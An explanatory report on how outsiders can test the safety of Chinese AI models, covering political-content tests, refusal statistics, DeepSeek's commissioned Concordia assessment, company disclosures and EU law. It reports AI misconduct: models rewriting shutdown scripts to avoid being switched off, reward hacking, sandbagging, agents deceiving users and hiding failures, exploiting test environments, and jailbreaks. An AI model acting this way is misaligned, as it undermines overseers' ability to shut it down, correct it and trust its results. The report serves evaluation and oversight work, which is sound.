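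The tracker does include Chinese start-ups. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. Some American models also did very badly, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. Because models from the same country differ this much, a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its agents behave.

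| Source of tests | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, main findings of 2025 | Not mentioned | Qwen | Hunyuan | Not mentioned |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | Doubao Seed 1.8, Seed-OSS-36B | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-235B | Hunyuan-A13B | None |
| US and UK governments | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
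| *Beam Model Technical Report*, biology tests, November 2026 | None | Qwen3.8-Max | None | None |

Only the Beam comparison covers a model from the second half of 2026. CAICT also tested Qwen coding models, in July 2025. Baidu has the least coverage of the four. Releasing ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview's weights would allow any well-equipped laboratory to add to it.

### Tests of political content

Researchers have tested Chinese models more widely for political control than for most other risks. They ask about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, and record whether the model refuses, gives an evasive reply or repeats the government's position. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) reviews several of these tests and finds all three responses among leading models. Three European assessments also found distorted answers on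 a subject outside China's domestic affairs, Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Some of this control is in the weights and remains when other companies build on them. Wang describes a chatbot in a Ugandan language that local developers made by retraining Alibaba's Qwen-3. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The answers about China very probably come from Qwen. The softened criticism of Uganda's government could also come from the material the developers used for retraining. Asking the original Qwen-3 the same questions would help show which source is responsible.

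A tester also has to distinguish political control from general caution about violence. One way is to ask matched questions about similar events in different countries, such as the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 and in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980. If a model describes Gwangju in detail but refuses to discuss Beijing, general caution about violence does not explain the refusal.

DeepSeek's models had strong political control but weak protection against misuse. CAISI found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, yet one of them answered nearly all malicious requests once testers used a jailbreak. This is strong evidence against assuming that if Doubao refuses a question about Tiananmen, it would also refuse to help with a weapon.

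Approval to launch a chatbot depends on how it answers political questions, while the national standard has no category for biological weapons. Political subjects are also easier to filter because they often involve a fairly small set of names, dates and places. A dangerous biology question may contain only ordinary laboratory vocabulary, and a student might ask a very similar question for good reasons.

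Political refusals show that a company has working filters and can enforce a rule across a very large service. This is some evidence that it could block more dangerous requests if it made this a priority, but not that it has done so.

### Finding out what caused a refusal

A tester often can't tell from a reply whether the model or a filter produced it. The difference matters for safety because a company can remove or weaken a filter in minutes without retraining the model.

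With an open model, testers can narrow down the cause much further by sending the same dangerous requests to a local copy and to the developer's API.

| Local copy | API | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Safety training; the API may have a filter as well |
| Answers | Refuses | A filter or hidden instruction at the developer |
| Refuses | Answers | Different settings, a different version or chance |
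| Answers | Answers | Neither the training nor any filter stopped this request |

To check whether an API filters a model's answers, a tester has to compare the API with the weights of the same version. If a tester compared the August weights of Qwen3.8-Max with the September version on Alibaba's API, and only the September version refused a request, that version's extra training could be the cause instead of a filter.

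Researchers have no local copy of Doubao to compare, but its replies can still suggest whether a refusal came from a filter or the model. A filter often returns the same stock sentence or an error code, while a model usually varies its wording and refers to the question. A reply that disappears halfway through suggests that a filter was reading it as the model wrote it. None of these signs is conclusive, since ByteDance could train a model to refuse in a fixed sentence.

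### Safeguards that change after launch

A refusal rate can go out of date even if the model stays the same. SecureBio began repeating the BioTIER test regularly in October 2026, after seeing scores shift between earlier runs. In those runs, the share of dangerous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). At first, the model itself declined to answer. Later, the API blocked almost all of the refused prompts, so Google had probably added a filter or made one stricter.

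Services can change quickly, and they don't always become stricter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless biology questions on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks by the API.

These are all American models, but ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can adjust their filters just as easily. Regular testing would be especially useful for Doubao because ByteDance publishes so little about its safeguards. A team could send the same 200 prompts every week, half dangerous and half harmless, and record the number and type of refusals. A sudden increase in stock replies would suggest a new filter. If the model started refusing more often in its own words, ByteDance would more likely have changed the model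 or its instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, concluded that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each. A model might refuse a dangerous request because it looks like a test question, then answer a more natural version from a real user. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Shanghai AI Laboratory includes sandbagging among the risks it assesses.

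According to The Indian Express, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and hidden their failures during tests. This does not establish evaluation awareness, because an agent can hide a failure without recognising that it is being tested. A search found no published figure for how often Doubao, Qwen, Hunyuan or Ernie recognises a test.

Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test by giving it each task in two versions. One version would have the usual signs of a test, such as a tidy folder, an invented company and an obvious temptation to misbehave, and the other would have the clutter of real work. Suppose an agent misbehaved in 2% of 400 artificial tasks and 6% of 400 realistic ones. The difference of 4 percentage points would exceed its 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, so chance would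 be an unlikely explanation. Testers would still have to check that the realistic tasks were not harder.

Open weights let researchers investigate more directly. They can read the model's reasoning before each answer, or find patterns in its internal calculations that appear when it treats a prompt as a likely test, then suppress those patterns to see how its answers change. They could do this with Qwen3.8-Max, but with Doubao they would have only its replies and whatever reasoning ByteDance chose to display.

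Some misbehaviour occurs before outsiders have any access to the system. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* examines what Chinese developers admit in their technical papers. The papers describe agents that made aggressive use of network access they already had, and in some cases crashed the developer's own systems. None reports that an agent broke out of a properly secured test environment or attacked an outside organisation. Since 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The absence of worse incidents from published papers is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

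### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose a tester sends Doubao 300 different requests for help with a chemical weapon, all plainly worded and in Chinese, and it refuses every one. The failure rate in the sample is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If Doubao gave a dangerous answer to a proportion *p* of such requests, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
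|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

If the true failure rate were 1%, this result would occur only about one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A rate of 0.5% remains quite possible. If people opened Doubao a billion times a day and one use in 100,000 were a request of this kind, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean 50 dangerous answers a day.

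The tester would need about 3,000 refusals without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Sending them through ByteDance's API would cost only about $14, but writing 3,000 different requests that a chemist considers realistic would be much more expensive. If the tester instead sent 30 requests 100 times each, the result would apply only to those 30 requests.

Scoring mistakes further raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If the automated judge detects only 80% of dangerous answers, 300 apparent refusals support an upper limit of about 1.2% instead of 1%. Human experts should therefore read a random sample of the answers the judge marked as safe.

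The result applies only to requests like those in the test. It does not cover other languages, long conversations, agents with access to tools or people who use jailbreaks. The results for DeepSeek show how much a jailbreak can change a model's responses. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reported. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

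## Testing with the company's cooperation or under legal powers

Companies can remove many of the obstacles to outside testing by cooperating, and some governments can order them to. Only ByteDance, for example, can switch off Doubao's filters and let a tester see how the model behaves without them. DeepSeek, a start-up, has provided the clearest Chinese example of cooperation so far, but a platform company could easily copy the arrangement.

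### The study DeepSeek commissioned

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, which also runs the regular risk monitoring platform, to assess V4 Pro 0813, a version of its main model. Concordia published the results on 26 November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome.

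These terms block the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report. DeepSeek still chose the evaluator and the model, and an evaluator that hopes for more commissions has some reason to be lenient. Concordia published several unflattering results, so these factors probably had little effect on the report.

The study covered five areas. For comparison, Concordia used DeepSeek's previous version (V4 Pro 0424), Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

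| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests; may make it easier to fix failed lab experiments and interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but is not the best of the tested models at advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
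| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, but sometimes interferes with its own shutdown |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. Concordia warns that this does not by itself make the model safe to deploy.

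### What testing with and without guardrails revealed

Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails. The difference was largest for customers who would run the model themselves. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without the additional guardrails and in 12% with them.

A tester who used only the guarded version would have reported 12%. That figure is a reasonable guide for DeepSeek's own customers, but a company running the bare model on its own servers could face a rate more than three times as high. A tester who used only the unguarded version would have overstated the risk to DeepSeek's customers. Neither test alone would have shown that the guardrails help but still let through about three in ten of the attempts that succeed against the bare model.

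Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large unless the test was very small. With 50 relevant cases in each setting, for example, the gap of 28 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

The results also show that much of the protection came from the guardrails. DeepSeek had made the model substantially safer than the previous version, but training had not removed its tendency to resist shutdown.

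The results for jailbreaks were similar. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. Companies can evidently filter many dangerous biology questions, even though these resemble ordinary ones.

With its guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. A company that could choose which results to publish could therefore make the same model look safe or unsafe, so readers need to know which setting the tester used to interpret a safety score.

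Researchers could make much the same comparison for Tencent's Hy4 without Tencent's help, since they can download its weights.

### What the study still lacked

DeepSeek's cooperation was limited. Concordia based its conclusions on black-box testing through an API, so it could see the model's outputs but not the calculations that produced them.

Concordia checked the test logs for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. It found many on well-known tests, including one of shutdown resistance, and advises caution in interpreting those results.

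A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, in which case the true rate is above 40%. It may instead treat the scenario as a puzzle and do what the story seems to call for, in which case the rate in real work could be much lower. The comparison between 40% and 12% is more reliable than either number alone, since the model could presumably detect the test in both settings. With access to the model's internals, Concordia could have checked how much detecting the test changed the model's behaviour.

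In the logs, the model also sometimes searched for the answer or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended. Concordia found few exact shortcuts of this kind, so they probably did not distort the scores much, but an agent that behaved this way could cause trouble in a customer's systems.

Only the developer, DeepSeek, can provide records of what it trained the model on, what its testers found and what has gone wrong since customers began using it. An evaluator with those records could check whether the dangerous behaviour seen in its own tests also occurs in real use. If the name V4 Pro 0813 refers to 13 August, the report came out more than three months later, too late to affect the original decision to offer this version.

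### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On 3 December, a week after the study, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could spread across society. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as the first of its kind in China written specifically for open-weight models.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models, then assigns one of three levels. It assesses each area separately because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be among the most dangerous in one of them.

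| Level | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Follow the standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analyse how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails, consider a gradual release and get approval from the ethics committee |
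| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show that the model stays below the red lines with enough margin, record the analysis internally and get the committee's approval |

If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, offer a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, Inc. Russia reported. The ethics committee has at least seven members. DeepSeek says it will separate the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases.

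Hosting a model and releasing its weights need separate approvals. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek could approve a model for its website and API without offering it for download. This follows from Concordia's results, since 12% might be acceptable on DeepSeek's own servers, where it can monitor for problems and tighten the guardrails, but 40% might not be in a file that nobody can recall.

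However, the levels depend on how capable a model is, not on how readily it misbehaves. Concordia found V4 Pro 0813 weaker than the best open model in every area, so it would be in L1 for all of them. DeepSeek could release it under the standard procedure, despite the shutdown result and the weak resistance to jailbreaks.

Judging models this way makes sense for deliberate misuse, because a weaker model gives attackers little that is new if they can already download a stronger one. It works poorly for loss of control. A business might choose DeepSeek's model because it is cheap, and if the model then resists shutdown, the existence of a more capable rival doesn't help. The levels can also shift without any change in the model. For example, a DeepSeek model could fall from L2 to L1 if Moonshot released a better open model.

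Testing without guardrails could close part of this gap, but reports differ on when DeepSeek requires it. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists it as a condition for L2. ChinaTechNews does too, but also describes it as a step before any release of weights. Requiring it before any release would be much better, since that would cover a model like V4 Pro 0813.

The most useful promise for outside researchers is that DeepSeek's future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model. Readers would then no longer have to guess whether a missing result means that nobody ran the test. But DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins, and its red lines rely on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, so outsiders will often be unable to tell how close a model came to the limit.

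DeepSeek has become much more open in just over a year. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of extreme risks. The evaluation's scope and timing were unknown, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

### Tencent's system card

Tencent has come closest to doing the same. On 20 November it released Hy4's weights and the system card it had promised at the model's launch. The 81-page card includes independent third-party evaluations of extreme risks, which makes Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish them in this form, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Its dangerous-capability tests and use of outside testers fill two of the largest gaps in the documents for the older Hy3.

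Not all of the testing was independent. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that two security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited the model and found no obvious risk from its ability to attack computers. Both laboratories may know a great deal about hacking, but they belong to Tencent, so their results are self-reported. Thorbecke does not name the outside evaluators, so anyone relying on their results should check who they were, which version they tested, whether the filters were on and whether Tencent could change their conclusions. DeepSeek and Concordia answered the last of these questions in the first paragraph of their summary.

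Tencent also tried to limit what Hy4 learned by removing training material on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and breaking into systems. It still trained the model on defensive security work, such as fixing flaws and writing proofs of concept (short programs that show a flaw is real). The two kinds of material are hard to separate, since a proof of concept is often the first step of an attack. Tencent told Reuters that its tests had also found Hy4 unable to make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier (Sunil and Baptista, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*).

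Outsiders can check these claims unusually well. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), Tencent released the base model as well as the finished one. A base model has been through pre-training but not the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. A tester can retrain the base model on a small set of hacking exercises and see how quickly it learns. If it catches up with other models after a few hundred examples, removing the data achieved little.

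Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, and customers could use the model for 16 days before they could read about its risks.

Even a good system card may miss incidents like one that occurred in October. Researchers reported that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had been seeking information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent disclosed that it had been using these agents to test other companies' models and that they had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Its review found no evidence of deliberate targeting, and the company said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible. Outsiders could see the requests arriving at Amap, but only Tencent had the records needed to explain them. A cooperation agreement that covered incident records as well as models would let an evaluator check such an explanation.

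### ByteDance's new safety department

ByteDance has announced much less. On 13 October the Chinese news site The Paper reported on an internal email about a new department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and protective systems, and monitor risks. The email mentions agents that exceed their authority, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. The Seed2.0 model card doesn't cover these subjects.

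According to the email, ByteDance will also work more closely with outside research institutions and third-party evaluators. This is a hopeful sign, but it is only a reported statement of intent to staff. The reports name no evaluator, model or date, so outsiders have few specifics to hold ByteDance to.

TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) adds that Yan Lin will lead the unit, with staff from the existing Responsible AI team and some from the Chat team. Yan reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, who is also in charge of building the models. The department can therefore raise concerns directly with the person who can delay a release, but who also has the most to lose from a delay. DeepSeek's promise to separate evaluation from release management addresses this problem, at least in theory.

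This unit is easy to confuse with ByteDance's AI data and safety department, which the company reportedly created in August. That department is a top-level division under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, and grew out of a data team from 2023. Despite the department's name, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes mostly work on training data, such as finding, cleaning and generating it. The department's existence is therefore very weak evidence that ByteDance tests its models for dangerous abilities.

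The next major Seed model will be a good test of the October promise. If ByteDance publishes safety results with it and names an outside evaluator, the new department will have made a practical difference to researchers. If the model card looks like the one for Seed2.0, researchers should give the email little weight.

### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba's position on outside testing is unclear because the company did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey earlier in the year. It added safeguards to Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed, which may have reduced the risk of misuse but also made the model harder to study. Thorbecke lists Alibaba among the companies that are taking safety more seriously, but bases this on those measures rather than on any outside evaluation.

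Thorbecke's newspaper column does not mention Baidu. It could easily be incomplete, but a researcher who wants to work with Baidu has no public programme to cite and would probably have to start with a direct request.

### Why companies refuse access, and what might change their minds

The simplest reason for a company to resist outside testing is to protect trade secrets, such as its model's design, its training data and how its filters work. Most safety tests require none of this information, only a fixed version of the model, permission to send dangerous requests and an endpoint without filters. A confidentiality agreement can protect the design while leaving the evaluator free to publish the results. When a test does require the model's internals, evaluators could run their software on the company's own machines and take away only the measurements.

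Companies also worry about misuse. An unfiltered version of Doubao would be useful to criminals, and so would a published list of prompts that defeat its safeguards. ByteDance could give unfiltered access only to named people, record what they do and close their accounts when the study ends. Evaluators can publish success rates and keep the prompts private, as Gray Swan does with its test questions. This concern barely applies to Hy4, because anyone can already download the model and run it without Tencent's filters.

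Conversation logs contain personal information, and Chinese law restricts sending it abroad, which makes it hard for companies to share the logs with foreign testers. Most studies don't need these logs because testers write their own prompts. If testers want to know how often something goes wrong in practice, the company could run an agreed search of its logs inside China and release only the totals. For example, ByteDance could report how many requests about chemical weapons Doubao's filters blocked in a month. An evaluator based in China could watch the search to confirm that ByteDance ran it as agreed.

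Political suspicion is a harder problem because it is mutual. Chinese companies have seen what bad publicity abroad can lead to. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, lists restrictions on DeepSeek's app in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, and instructions to staff at NASA and the US Navy not to use it. When the US government published its tests of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary used them to argue against foreign AI in general. A manager at Alibaba might reasonably conclude that helping foreign evaluators is likely to hurt the company.

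A company's models can be tested even if it refuses to cooperate. The US government evaluated DeepSeek's models without needing the company's cooperation, and a company that refuses loses the chance to correct mistakes before publication. However, many foreign readers would doubt a favourable report from a Chinese evaluator paid by the company. One solution would be for a Chinese and a foreign evaluator to agree on the tests in advance, run them separately on the same version of the model and both publish their results. Matching results would be harder for either side to dismiss. Concerns about who can read users' data would still need a separate investigation of servers and laws.

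Experts quoted by DIGITIMES in 2025 said that Beijing's close watch on AI also encouraged companies to keep risk evaluations quiet, to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, contrasted this with American companies, whose published risk reports also help them raise money. The argument has weakened since then, because Tencent and DeepSeek have published risk information and Chinese officials now openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. A cautious company could start by publishing a short report and giving the full one to the regulator, which already receives test accounts before a launch.

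All of these arrangements give more access than an ordinary customer account but less than a complete download, and people in the field often call them structured access. They take some of the company's staff time. A company that rejects all of them is probably either more concerned about the results than the staff time or has not thought about it.

### What European law can require

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so it does not have to rely on a company's voluntary cooperation.

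| What the law provides for | Which models | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | The public |
| Technical documentation | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | The Commission, if it asks |
| Safety testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Models with systemic risk | Mainly the Commission |
| Reports of serious incidents | Models with systemic risk | The Commission and, where relevant, national authorities |
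| Access for an official evaluation | Models the Commission decides to investigate | The Commission and any experts it appoints |

The last and most extensive power lets the Commission test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents do not settle whether it is following the law. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have large businesses in Europe, so they could not easily ignore a fine.

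The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough estimate of how much training text would bring each model to the law's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training text needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | About 18 trillion tokens |
| Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | About 23 trillion tokens |
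| Hy4 | 49 billion | About 34 trillion tokens |

If Alibaba trained its two Max models on roughly as many tokens as Qwen3, which used 36 trillion, both are well over the threshold. Hy4 could be above or below it. Seed 2.1 can't be estimated this way because ByteDance has not published the model's size. A company can try to persuade the Commission that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

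Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter sets out practices that providers of the most advanced models can use to meet their legal duties (European Commission, 2025). None of the four platform companies was among the first signatories in August 2025. They can comply in other ways but must convince the Commission that their methods are adequate.

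The code expects companies to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, which could make work like Concordia's valuable in Europe as well as in China. In 2026 the EU's AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be. This suggests that European officials are willing to listen to a Chinese evaluator, though the invitation is not an accreditation. DeepSeek may have had European rules in mind, since it uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and its four risk areas closely match those in the code.

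The Commission does not appear to have used its powers on a model from any of the four companies, but it has had them for only four months, and a request for documents could well remain confidential. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app in early 2025 under privacy law, over how the company handled personal information, not what the model could do.

European law also has important gaps when applied to these companies. The Commission has no power over the model inside Doubao as long as ByteDance offers it only in China. The rules would cover the model behind Dola, the assistant's overseas version, if ByteDance offered Dola in the EU. The Commission could order Alibaba to stop distributing its open model Qwen3.8-Max, but it could not retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. Most of what a company hands over goes to officials, so an independent researcher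 may learn no more from a European investigation than from a Chinese one.

Researchers can still look for the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires even for open models. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max and Hy4 are too new for that extension. If Alibaba offers Qwen3.8-Max in Europe without a summary, researchers can report that specific failure. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an official evaluation.

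Such an alert would need evidence in a form that officials can use. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software for producing it. The system runs every model under the same fixed conditions, using a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. It then links each test to a specific harm, and each harm to one of the EU's legal categories, such as cyber offence or loss of control. It uses specific harms as a middle step because the legal categories are very broad and most tests are narrow. For example, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw would count towards the harm of computer break-ins, which falls under cyber offence.

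The team chose the tests it judged most informative, so another team might give the same model a different overall score. When the system uses an ordinary API, it can only test the model with the company's filters in place. But anyone with enough computing power could run it on the downloaded weights of Hy4 or Qwen3.8-Max and give the results to the scientific panel, without asking Tencent or Alibaba first.
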